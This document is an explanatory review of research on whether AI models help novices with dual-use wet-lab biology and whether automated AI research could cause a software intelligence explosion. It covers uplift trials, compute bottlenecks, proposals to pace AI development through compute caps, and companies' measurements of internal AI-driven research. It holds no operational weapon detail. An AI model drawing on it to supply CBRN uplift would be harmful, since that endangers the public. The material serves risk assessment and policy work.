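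The headline figure, that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate (interval 2.63 to 6.87), is a ratio of odds, where odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. The ratio of accuracies is about 3.4, which is fairer to compare with Active Site's 1.42, a ratio of success rates, although the tasks differ too much for a precise comparison.

On three of the four tests with expert results, novices with AI outscored experts who had only the internet. On a test of virology troubleshooting, the novices scored 28% with AI and 5% without, while the experts scored 22%. The models often scored even higher working alone, which suggests that the novices lowered the models' scores. But fewer than a fifth of the AI group's answers were right overall, so the novices' lead over the experts partly reflects how hard the tests were.

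On one test, participants with AI scored about the same as those without it. The researchers had given everyone the published paper that the problem was based on, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this spared participants much of the work AI would have helped with. An error in the instructions and some refusals by the models also affected the test, so this explanation is plausible but not established. If it is correct, much of AI's value to a novice lies in finding the right information, and AI would help less where people already have that information.

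Overconfidence was common in both groups. When participants with AI said they were completely certain, they were right about 45% of the time, compared with roughly 35% for those without AI. In a laboratory, a wrong answer can waste a week, because the person finds out only after the cells have grown or died.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (July 2026) compares published trials, including several smaller studies. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) The smaller studies and OpenAI's 2024 trial, which Chan and colleagues summarise, show the same rough division.

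| Study | Participants | Setting | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Laboratory | No significant gain in completion; modest progress |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | 10 novices | Laboratory | 3 of 5 succeeded first time, against 1 of 5 |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 8 people | Laboratory | No evidence of uplift |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Computer | About 17% accuracy, against 5% |
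| Anthropic, Claude 4 models | Novices | Written plans | 2.53 times the control result with Opus 4, 1.70 times with Sonnet 4 |
| RAND, 2024 | 15 small teams | Written plans | No significant difference (P = 0.64) |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 100 students and experts | Written answers | Slight gain, not significant |

The two studies from 2024 found little benefit from AI even on written tasks, and both used models that were old by the time of the Active Site trial. Model quality may therefore explain as much of the pattern as the difference between written and laboratory work. None of these studies had the same people use the same models on the same problem, first in a written exercise and then in a laboratory, which a proper comparison would require.

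### Few people finished

The most obvious weakness of the Active Site trial is that only nine of the 153 participants completed the core workflow. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised completion from 6.6% to about 12%. So even if AI had doubled the odds, the trial would most likely have produced a null result. It would have missed a tripling about a quarter of the time.

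The partial results partly address this objection because they are based on many more successes. If AI had transformed what novices can do, the effect should have shown up there, but these results suggest a modest gain. The upper end of the interval is evidence against an improvement much larger than 2.6-fold on a typical task with those models and those users. It is much weaker evidence against a 1.5-fold or twofold improvement, which could still matter if many people made the attempt.

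The low completion rates surprised people who know the field. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the result, including biosecurity experts, virologists and "superforecasters" with strong records of prediction. The median forecast was 12% without AI and 27% with it. Virologists overestimated beginners the most, at 30% and 40%, perhaps because they had forgotten how much they once had to learn. Superforecasters came closest, at 8% and 16%. After learning the result, most respondents lowered their estimates of outbreak risk or left them unchanged.

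By contrast, over half of the internet-only group succeeded at cell culture, more than the planners had expected for a task that supposedly depends on learning from a mentor. Hong and colleagues interpret this as challenging the assumption that novices always find such skills hard to learn alone. The result fits Jia and colleagues' complaint that "tacit knowledge" covers too many different things, although completing one task tells us little about a person's chances of completing the whole workflow.

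### Bad hands or bad advice?

Many readers took the trial as proof that tacit knowledge was the obstacle, and the participants' own reports gave that view some support. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, as one would expect if people needed to watch somebody do the work. Between the second and eighth weeks, the AI group came to see AI as less helpful, while the other group became more confident that AI would have helped them.

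*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a later study of the same data, points to a different cause. Researchers at SecureBio and the research organisation RAND read the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks, concentrating on one task that began with a decision people could make entirely at a computer. According to the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people who started the task got that decision right. Only 12 of the 60 completed the task successfully, so the hands-on part seemed to be what stopped most of the others.

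The notebooks showed that only 29 people began their last attempt with a plan that could work. Of those, 12 (41%) succeeded, compared with 21% in the original count. The other 31, out of 48 who failed in total, had made a wrong decision before the hands-on work began and could not have succeeded however skilled they were. The models had often given them wrong advice.

The 41% may overstate how well novices would do, because people who got the decision right were probably more careful or more able than the rest and would have done better in the lab too. Some of the 31 would also have failed even with a perfect plan. Still, the reanalysis attributes a large group of failures to information problems rather than physical ones. It also explains, without appealing to muscle memory, how AI could do so well in tests and so poorly in the trial. The models were wrong about things that mattered, and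 novices couldn't tell.

The reanalysis affects what a forecaster should put in the fixed share. The task had looked like a skill barrier that better models would barely touch, but much of it now looks like the sort of mistake that better models stop making. According to Rodriguez and colleagues, models from 2026 no longer make it. They also found that the 2025 models did much worse on poorly worded questions, which are the kind a novice asks.

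### Newer models

The participants used models that are now more than a year out of date. Four new frontier models came out while the study was running, according to a post from METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI. In the post, one of the trial's authors says that it cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year of dedicated work. Companies usually have days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. The author proposes running large trials perhaps twice a year to check how far the quicker tests can be trusted.

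No comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models seems to have appeared yet. The closest study is a much smaller planning exercise. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes how novices made plans using either the company's Beam model or a rival, Kimi K3. There was no group without AI because Reflection wanted to know whether releasing Beam would add to the existing risk. The result was not statistically significant, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. Reflection says its wet-lab trials are at an early stage.

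British government testers have reported stronger effects than Active Site did. The AI Security Institute found that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write feasible protocols for recreating a virus, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. The institute also said that novices with AI can succeed at hard laboratory tasks. This second finding conflicts less with the Active Site trial than it seems to, because some of Active Site's novices also succeeded, both with AI and without it. Measuring AI's contribution would require the success rate of similar people without AI, which the article doesn't give for the laboratory work.

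Higher test scores also don't settle how much today's models would help in the laboratory. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the test tasks no longer distinguish between models, and that recent gains are concentrated in the difficult tasks thought to matter most for real risks. Those gains are some reason to expect more help from today's models than from those of 2025. But models already outscored experts on several tests in 2025, and that advantage did not carry over to the laboratory.

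Practical research decisions remain harder for AI than test questions. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records of 20 real projects in drug discovery and genomics, each cut off just before the scientists chose their next experiment. The best two agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the marking criteria. They interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. One-sentence hints improved their choices, so they had the knowledge but failed to apply it. The benchmark comes from a company in the field, and agents scored points for doing what the original laboratory did, which may not always have been the best choice.

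Parry and colleagues' respondents had seen the 2025 result but not the reanalysis, and they expected little change. Their median forecast for the AI group was 7% for a repeat of the trial in 2026 and 11% for one in 2030. If nearly half of the people who attempted a task failed because of advice that newer models get right, a result well above 7% would not be surprising. Even then, most novices would not finish unless the models also helped with the hands-on work.

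### Novices or trained people?

Another objection is that novices are the wrong people to study. State programmes and Aum Shinrikyo both employed trained scientists. Someone with years of laboratory experience already has much of the tacit knowledge that a novice lacks, and can ask better questions and notice when a model is wrong. Hong and colleagues suggest this as one reason AI appears to help researchers more than it helped their participants. On this view, AI could first become dangerous when used by experienced scientists, whom the trial deliberately excluded.

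The evidence on trained people is thin and comes from written work. In OpenAI's 2024 study, accuracy on a ten-point scale was 0.88 points higher with AI among 50 biology experts and 0.25 points higher among 50 students, but neither gain was statistically significant. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports a larger effect in a trial with PhD-level biologists. Those with AI scored 0.64 on average, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet, but assessors judged none of their plans fully workable. Nobody appears to have published a randomised trial of trained biologists doing the laboratory work.

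Such a trial would be hard to run. Experts are harder to recruit than students, and success in original research is harder to define than success at an established procedure. Research with dangerous uses also needs closer oversight. METR's post lists these obstacles and argues that researchers should start piloting the designs now.

Chan and colleagues expect AI's benefit to depend on the skills and resources people already have. Lone individuals mostly gain information and help with troubleshooting, and remain limited by their skills and facilities. An organised group can make more use of the same information by pooling its members' skills. States may gain the least in relative terms because they start from a high level, but a small improvement could matter more in absolute terms. To illustrate with invented figures, raising a novice's chance of finishing a difficult project from 1% to 2%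 doubles it, while raising an expert team's chance from 40% to 50% multiplies it by only 1.25 but adds ten times as many percentage points.

Novice trials are still useful. There are far more novices than experts, so even a small rise in their chance of success could add up if many of them tried. Physical skill should also matter most for novices, so they are the right people for testing whether AI can supply it. The Active Site result helps answer that narrow question but is a poor guide to the total risk.

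The two sides in this debate also disagree about what the historical record implies. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) argues that models can already guide motivated users. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's account suggests that even qualified scientists struggle without a stable organisation around them. AI is a plausible substitute for a mentor if what is scarce is knowledge that one person can absorb, but a chatbot replaces much less if what is scarce is a team that has learned to work together in one place. The Active Site and Los Alamos trials can't distinguish between these possibilities, because each participant worked separately.

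*Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) describes five cases, disclosed by Anthropic in September, in which scientists had used Claude for research that could have supported harmful work. The cases show that trained people bring questions about such research to AI models, but not how much the answers helped or what the scientists intended.

### Laboratory automation and DNA synthesis

Automation is one of two developments in public reports that could change how much of the work depends on people in a laboratory. Chan and colleagues review experiments in which AI agents planned routine procedures and robots carried them out, in one case with results comparable to manual work. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* mentions automated wet labs as a future possibility and adds that AI agents already let expert users test many more designs than before.

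A robot that handles samples reliably could replace some of the skill that novices lack and prevent many of their failed attempts. But a person without laboratory skill would then need access to an automated laboratory, whose owners can decide whom they serve and what they run. For now, most scientists work without automated laboratories. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI heavily but get less help from it in the laboratory.

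The second is DNA synthesis, which turns a digital sequence into physical DNA. Chan and colleagues call it a critical control point because a design has to become a molecule before it can do anything. Providers can screen orders for sequences of concern, and policymakers are debating how to keep that screening effective as AI-assisted design improves. Screening is a delay that people chose to create, unlike the time a culture takes to grow. Better AI could make screening harder, but governments and companies can strengthen it without waiting for the next trial.

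## Automated AI research: what waits on computing power

Experiments in AI research are computer programs, so researchers don't have to wait for cultures to grow or for a target's staff to open a message. Most of the physical delays depend on how many chips a company has, how long they take to train a model, and how soon the company can get more. People disagree about how much AI could speed up the research without more chips.

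### The stages of AI research

In July 2025, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held a workshop on automating AI research. Participants came from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. The workshop report, *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), uses a list of six activities from a small qualitative study of AI researchers and engineers. The middle column of the table below follows the report's rough division between research scientists and research engineers.

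| Activity | Who mostly does it | What it waits on |
|---|---|---|
| Forming hypotheses | Scientists | Ideas and earlier results |
| Designing experiments | Scientists | Judgement about what is worth testing |
| Running experiments | Engineers | Working code, then chips and running time |
| Analysing results | Engineers | Mostly thought, sometimes further runs |
| Communicating | Both | Other people's time |
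| Studying other work | Both | Reading |

When people do the thinking, running experiments is the only one of the six activities that needs a lot of *compute*, or computing power. Once AI does the thinking, all six do, because the AI itself runs on chips. A company must then divide its chips between running the AI and running the AI's experiments.

AI can already do much of the technical work around an experiment. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes CORE-Bench, a test in which a model gets the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce the results. Success rates rose from roughly 20% in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later. But reproducing an experiment doesn't require deciding which one to run, and it doesn't shorten the time the code takes to run.

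Toner and colleagues give no durations for the six activities, so their list can't be used to calculate a fixed share. A single project's schedule would also be a poor guide, because researchers can work on something else while an experiment runs. The number of experiments a company's chips can complete limits its overall output. In a hypothetical company with 1,000 research chips, where each experiment uses 100 chips for two days, the chips can complete five experiments a day, however many researchers there are. If slow coding had left the chips idle half the time, AI could double the company's output by keeping them busy, but could not raise it further without changing the experiments. A series of ten experiments, each building on the one before, would still take at least 20 days.

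### Three limits set by hardware

The number of experiments a company can run on its existing chips depends on their size, and some have been growing. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 improvements to pretraining, the long first phase of training, that were used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Among the improvements that took significant resources to develop, the compute used doubled every year. If that trend continued on a fixed stock of chips, a company could run half as many such projects after one year and an eighth as many after three. But the trend may overstate how much compute the projects needed, because companies were buying chips throughout this period and researchers with more compute may run larger experiments than necessary.

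Pretraining the most powerful models can occupy large data centres for several months, according to Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson. If each generation of AI can design only a slightly better successor, and each successor takes months to train, progress can't go much faster than the training runs allow.

The length of a run is partly a choice, though. Companies weigh finishing early against training a larger model, and, like Gustafson's physicists, they have often used better machines for bigger jobs instead of shorter ones. A company that expected its model to be out of date within weeks would have a strong reason to choose shorter runs.

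Hardware growth is the slowest of these limits to change. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, estimated that OpenAI used around 10 to 15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. Together, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories within Google and Meta probably used less than half. These companies can therefore expand their computing power faster than chip production grows for a while by taking a larger share of the world's supply. Once they have most of it, their growth depends much more directly on how fast manufacturers make chips.

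*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models how slower growth in compute would affect AI progress. It uses METR's time horizon, which measures the length of tasks AI can complete by the time a skilled person would need for them. Compute and time horizons both grew at steady exponential rates from 2019 to 2025. In the model, the two growth rates are proportional, so a slowdown in compute slows capabilities too. Because the model ties algorithmic progress to investment in compute, it rules out an explosion driven by software alone by assumption and can't be used as evidence against one.

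By contrast, *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, infers that capabilities depend less on compute than people had believed, because companies can find new training methods that need only a fraction of it. Time horizons grew unusually fast in 2024 and 2025, although spending on compute did not speed up to match. That is some evidence against a strict link between compute and capabilities, but one good new method could produce a burst of progress that later fades. The author's best guess was a slowdown in 2026 and 2027.

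### A software intelligence explosion

In a *software intelligence explosion*, AI improves AI software faster and faster on a fixed amount of hardware. "Software" here means everything except the machines, including the design of models, the methods and data used to train them, and the programs that turn a model into an agent. This matters for forecasts because the process would not have to wait for chips to be manufactured, which is the slowest limit.

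Eth and Davidson consider what happens once AI can do every task in AI research. Training a model takes far more compute than running one copy of it, so a company that could train a frontier model in 2025 could probably run hundreds of thousands of copies once training ended. The research workforce would suddenly become much larger. Whether progress then keeps accelerating depends on how quickly improvements get harder to find.

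They illustrate this with a toy model. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and after two papers AI software becomes twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two researchers. The outcome depends on how many papers the next doubling takes.

| Doubling | AI researchers at work | Papers needed if each doubling takes 3 times as many | Months | Papers needed if each takes 1.5 times as many | Months |
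|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |

If each doubling of the workforce requires twice as many papers as the last, the pace stays constant, because the larger workforce exactly offsets the extra papers. If it requires three times as many, progress slows down, or "fizzles". If it requires one and a half times as many, each doubling takes three quarters as long as the last. Mathematically, infinitely many doublings would then fit into eight months, though physical limits would stop a real process well before that.

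Outside the toy model, they summarise the same contest in one number, *r*, which is how many times software doubles each time the total research done on it doubles. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1. If *r* is 3 and the first doubling takes a month, the next three take 19, 12 and 7.6 days. If *r* is 0.7, each doubling takes about 35% longer than the last. Progress could still be fast while it slows, because with the same one-month first doubling, software would improve about 30-fold in a little under a year.

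Historical estimates of *r* vary a lot. For image recognition, Epoch AI's central estimate was 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for four other kinds of software ran from 0.8 for chess programs to 3.5 for programs that solve a class of logic problems. Eth and Davidson guessed 1 to 4 for AI software as a whole, after allowing for new capabilities that measures of efficiency miss. But compute grew throughout the years these estimates cover, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from extra experiments. For fixed hardware, Eth and Davidson lowered their guess to between 0.5 and 2, a range that includes both a fizzle and an explosion.

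### The compute objection

Davidson calls the need for compute the best objection to a software intelligence explosion, and sets it out in Forethought's note on compute bottlenecks before answering it. It rests on four premises:

1. AI researchers usually can't tell whether an idea works without running an experiment.
2. Experiments need compute, and a software intelligence explosion by definition gets no more of it.
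3. Cleverer researchers can get more out of a given amount of compute, but only up to a point.
4. Ideas get harder to find, so each further improvement takes more experiments than the last.

AI researchers could therefore speed up progress for a while by planning experiments better, but they would eventually reach a maximum pace. After that, progress would slow down, no matter how many more AI researchers the company ran.

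In economists' terms, this argument treats research labour and compute as complements, with ρ below zero in the CES function. Epoch AI made the argument this way, using an elasticity of substitution of 0.7 taken from a study of American manufacturing. If labour and compute have equal weights, research could reach at most about six times its current pace. Nearly everyone in the debate accepts that experiments matter, but they disagree about what exactly is in short supply and how high the limit is.

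### Cheaper experiments and shorter training

Eth and Davidson reply that researchers can run more experiments on the same number of chips by improving their algorithms. When they find an algorithm that needs half as much compute for the same result, the company with 1,000 chips can run ten experiments a day instead of five. If someone could train a model like GPT-3 on a laptop, every researcher with a laptop could run experiments on models of that size.

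The same reply applies to training time. If algorithms become 30 times as efficient, a company can train a model that is effectively ten times larger in a third of the time, cutting a two-month run to 20 days. If every run took half as long as the one before, all the runs after the first would together take no longer than the first. Eth and Davidson conclude that training time would probably delay an explosion, not prevent it. They concede that this argument fails if a leap in ability always requires a long training run.

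A sceptic can answer that only experiments close in size to the largest models matter. As algorithms improve, companies train more ambitious models, and an idea that works in a small model may fail in a big one. Small experiments on older models would then be of little use. Davidson has a good historical reply. Over the previous ten years, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of possible near-frontier experiments fell. If these experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and Davidson sees no sign that it did.

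That counts against a strict dependence on near-frontier experiments, but it doesn't show that they are unimportant. The number of researchers and the total amount of compute both rose quickly over the same years, and either could have made up for the shortage. In a software intelligence explosion, only the number of researchers would keep rising.

Small experiments can also replace large ones if their results hold at larger scales. OpenAI accurately predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. Eth and Davidson take this to suggest that AI researchers could skip many large experiments. But they also mention that each increase in computing power let researchers look for good algorithms at a new scale, where nobody had looked before and improvements were easy to find. With fixed hardware, those easy improvements would run out, and returns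 could diminish faster than in the past.

### How fast could progress go?

Davidson's other arguments concern how high the maximum pace is. Economists' estimates of ρ, applied to AI research with equal weights, put it between roughly 2 and 100 times today's pace. Davidson finds anything below 10 implausible and anything below 30 fairly implausible. An unlimited supply of brilliant researchers could shrink experiments, stop them as soon as the result was clear, remove bugs in advance and speed up all the software the company uses. Most of these options have no equivalent in a washing-machine factory. In a survey Davidson cites, the median guess of eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times as fast if everyone at a company were as good as its best employee.

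Davidson also thinks the maximum could rise quickly. Firms may need years to reorganise around an input that has become plentiful, but AI researchers who think very fast might do it in days or weeks. In principle they could replace compute completely by working through an experiment's calculations in their heads, though Davidson accepts that nobody could do this in practice.

Davidson concludes from this that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, and that the difference hardly matters early on. The CES formula only partly supports the second claim. With equal weights, ten times as much research labour makes progress 3.2 times as fast at ρ = 0 and 2.8 times as fast at −0.2, which is close. But the gap widens as labour grows. The figures are 32 and 10 with a thousand times as much labour, and 316 and 20 with 100,000 times as much.

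Overall, Davidson estimates a 10 to 40% chance that software improvements alone will increase effective training compute 100,000-fold within a year. (Effective compute counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips.) The estimate depends heavily on the belief that a low maximum is implausible, which is close to the point in dispute. Davidson acknowledges that a sceptic could accept a low maximum and defend it. Much of the disagreement therefore comes from different intuitions about what brilliant researchers could do with today's chips, which no company has been able to test.

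### A world with one researcher

In a thought experiment from one reply to Davidson's note, the world's only AI researcher is a slow person named Bob. His pace would be a poor guide to how fast AI research could go with the same chips. Today's mix of labour and compute may be just as arbitrary as the mix in Bob's world, so it may not show where the limit lies.

The CES formula shows how much this could matter. Suppose, with invented figures, that our world has 10,000 times as much research labour as Bob's and the same chips. If labour and compute have equal weights in our world and ρ is −0.4, the maximum pace is 5.7 times ours. Our pace is about 1,900 times Bob's, so the maximum is more than 10,000 times Bob's. A forecaster in Bob's world who also assumed equal weights would have estimated the maximum at 5.7 times Bob's pace, because that assumption treats any existing mix of labour and compute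 as balanced.

But the forecaster in Bob's world could have avoided the mistake by setting the weight on compute equal to compute's share of research spending, which is the right weight if a company divides its money sensibly. With one researcher and a world's worth of chips, another researcher would be extremely valuable, so wages would take nearly all of the budget and the weight on compute would be small. At ρ = −0.4, a compute share of 20% implies a maximum of about 56 times the current pace, while a share of 80% implies 1.7 times. The thought experiment is a good objection to assuming equal weights, but it doesn't show that the true maximum is high. The maximum could be lower than Davidson's figures if AI companies already spend most of their research money on compute.

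### Data from four laboratories

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, by Parker Whitfill of MIT and Cheryl Wu of Yale, is the first attempt to measure the relationship in AI research. Its data cover OpenAI from 2016 to 2024, DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, Anthropic from 2022 to 2024, and DeepSeek in 2023 and 2024, for a total of 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

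The method relies on compute having become much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. A company that can easily use compute in place of researchers should respond by buying a lot more compute per employee, while one that needs them in fixed proportions should hardly change the ratio. The elasticity of substitution, σ, is the percentage by which compute per employee rises when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute.

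Whitfill and Wu estimated it in two ways.

| What researchers are assumed to need | Estimated σ | Standard error | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | 2.58 | 0.34 | Labour and compute are good substitutes |
| Near-frontier experiments | −0.10 | 0.18 | Labour and experiments are almost perfect complements |

An elasticity of 2.58 means that when the price of compute halves relative to wages, a company uses six times as much compute per employee. In that case, a limit on compute would not stop an intelligence explosion. The model does not allow an elasticity below zero, but the estimate of −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, more thinking is useless without more experiments.

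The answers conflict because they depend on whether researchers need compute in general or experiments near the frontier. A unit of compute got far cheaper, and companies still spent a growing share of their money on it, as one would expect if it was replacing labour. But the largest models grew so quickly that an experiment of nearly the same size became more expensive, even relative to wages. If the same spending is counted as buying these experiments, its share grew despite the rising price, as one would expect if companies couldn't do without them. Davidson and the sceptics disagree about which of the two researchers need, and the regression can't settle it.

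The data on research compute, which matter most here, are also weak. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures, so they assumed that every company in every year used a third as much compute for research as for training, based on a single press report about OpenAI in 2024. Under that assumption, the number of frontier-sized experiments a company could run never changes, yet the second estimate is supposed to measure how that number responds. They warn that the estimate could be badly wrong for this reason. Their headcounts also include staff who do no research, and many of their wage figures come from job advertisements and salary websites.

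The favourable estimate is fragile too. When they changed how they calculated the price of compute, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89. A value below 1 would make labour and compute complements and limit the pace of progress, yet they describe the results as qualitatively similar. Using only data from 2020 onwards, they got 1.49 with a standard error of 0.67, which is compatible with values above or below 1. In a later forum comment, Whitfill accepted that the estimate based on compute is wrong if better algorithms also make experiments cheaper. In that case, the true price of compute would have fallen further than the data showed, and correcting for this should lower the estimate.

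If σ is below 1, a software intelligence explosion is possible in their model only if ideas become easier to find as algorithms improve. They think this is unlikely, because a fixed number of human researchers could then set off an explosion without AI. If σ is above 1, an explosion is possible but not certain, because the difficulty of finding ideas could outweigh the extra labour.

### When the feedback sustains itself

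Whitfill returned to the question with a larger group of economists in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026). They ask when progress would keep accelerating without any growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs, and call this *self-sustaining acceleration*. Fully automating research isn't enough to produce it, because automated researchers can also run out of easy ideas or experiments.

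In their basic model, better algorithms affect later progress in two ways. They make the next improvement easier or harder to find, and they make AI more capable, which helps it to find improvements. Each effect is an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing caused by a 1% change in another. Progress accelerates by itself if

direct effect + (effect of algorithms on capability × effect of capability on research) > 1

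In an invented example, the direct effect is 0.6, a 1% improvement in algorithms makes AI 0.5% more capable, and a 1% gain in AI capability makes research 0.4% more productive. The total is 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.8, which is below 1, so progress slows down. If AI became useful enough to raise the 0.4 to 1, the total would be 1.1 and progress would accelerate. If researchers then ran short of compute for experiments, more capable AI would help less, and the total could drop below 1 again, ending the acceleration.

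Cunningham and colleagues list shortages that could weaken the feedback in this way. Companies might lack people with research judgement, good data, or enough compute to run experiments, train models or run the AI researchers. In a broader feedback, more capable AI earns money that pays for chips and data. That could loosen the limit on compute, but no faster than manufacturers can supply chips and power companies can supply electricity.

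They also made a rough calculation with existing data, measuring capability on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. For acceleration to sustain itself, each additional point has to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. Reports of how much AI helps engineers suggest that each point has raised it by about 9% since the first coding agents appeared. By this calculation, the feedback was not yet strong enough, though it had been getting stronger.

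The gap between 9% and 15% is not large compared with the errors in either number. The 9% comes from company reports about individual engineers, whose gains may not carry over to the whole research programme. In a July 2026 note for METR, Whitfill and Tom Cunningham called the calibration very loose and a first draft. They also wrote that the evidence for any particular bottleneck is not overwhelming, and that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

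### Two camps

People at the CSET workshop who held strong views fell into two groups. One expected rapid progress towards full automation and AI far more capable than people. The other expected slower progress that levels off while AI still falls short of people in some important areas. Toner and colleagues found that participants often talked past each other because they understood the workings of automation differently.

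In the scenario behind the fastest forecasts, AI takes over a growing share of the work and clears each bottleneck as it appears, raising productivity by perhaps 20% at first, then tenfold, then a hundredfold. In a variant, AI automates just as much of the work, but the discoveries are too small to keep the process going. Some participants instead relied on Amdahl's law, expecting activities that AI can't do, such as devising whole research programmes or operating data centres, to hold back the rest. Others thought progress would keep creating new kinds of work for people, who would stay central even if research went very fast.

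Toner and colleagues doubt that evidence will settle the matter in advance, because each side can explain away the other's evidence. When AI takes over more research tasks, those who expect rapid progress see momentum, while sceptics reply that those tasks were unusually easy to specify and check. Evidence about compute, which the report lists as one possible bottleneck, is just as ambiguous, because a company far below its maximum pace looks much like one that has no maximum. The participants disagreed widely about how likely an explosion is, but they broadly agreed that it is possible and that governments and companies should prepare for it.

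The report recommends tracking some figures that only AI companies have, including how much compute goes to experiments designed mainly by people and how much to those designed mainly by AI. Anthropic published something close to this in September 2026. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three measures, including how a company allocates its compute. For the week of 13 to 20 July, AI-driven research used about 12% of Anthropic's compute for AI research and development, and safety work about 6%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. According to the Chinese news report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (IT之家, 2026), Anthropic also cautioned that safety research usually needs less compute than training frontier models, so safety's share of compute doesn't show the total effort.

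AI-driven work used 12% of Anthropic's research compute, so giving it all of that compute would provide only about eight times as much and leave none for other research. Further growth would have to come from more chips or more efficient software. But data from a single week at one company can't show a trend, and the published shares don't separate compute for running AI researchers from compute for their experiments. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish that split, along with spending on staff and data. Those figures would also replace the assumption of equal weights questioned in the Bob thought experiment.

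If AI does take over all the research, limiting compute may become the main way to control its speed. The Decoder describes a scenario from Anthropic in which AI fully improves itself and only compute limits the pace. To control that pace, Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies move compute from capabilities research to serving customers and safety research. Auditors would verify how companies use their chips. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap on capabilities research from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year, which they think is probably too short to prevent disaster without further measures. Any such estimate depends on how well AI researchers could make up for the missing compute by thinking harder, and Whitfill and Wu's data are compatible with almost any answer.

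## Measured acceleration inside AI companies

AI companies have begun to publish figures on how much AI speeds up their own work. The figures range from a 52-fold gain to no significant change, largely because they measure different things: how fast a piece of software runs, how much code an engineer writes, how much a researcher gets done, or how soon a company's models improve. The gains tend to get smaller in that order. *Researcher uplift* is the gain in one researcher's output, and *R&D speedup* is the gain in the pace of the whole programme, which also depends on compute.

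### Anthropic's figures from June 2026

In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reported three large gains.

| What Anthropic measured | Gain | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Running speed of a small AI training program after the model had rewritten it | About 52-fold | The program before the rewrite |
| Code merged per engineer per day, second quarter of 2026 | 8-fold | 2024 |
| Research staff's own estimates of their output (median of 130 people) | About 4-fold | The same work without any AI |

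The 52-fold figure measures the speedup of the program, which is different from the speedup of anyone's work. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a 3-fold speedup on the same task in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4-fold. Anthropic cautions that the size of the gain depends on how much room for improvement the original code leaves. The model also didn't have to decide what was worth doing, because the task came with a fixed goal and test.

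An open-ended project gave a similar result. Anthropic had a group of Claude agents research whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 hours of combined running time, using about $18,000 of computing. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the method didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

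The eightfold rise in code comes closer to measuring everyday work, though Anthropic says it almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. The company also expects that the true uplift in March, when it polled the 130 staff, was somewhat less than fourfold.

It isn't obvious what "4-fold" means. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt suggests it could mean that the company would be equally happy to lose all AI assistance if its technical staff could instead do everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. Greenblatt thought it very unlikely that AI was already that useful. In May, METR (2026) had also questioned a staff survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report, which it considered weak evidence because of the sample size, the framing and the coarseness of the questions.

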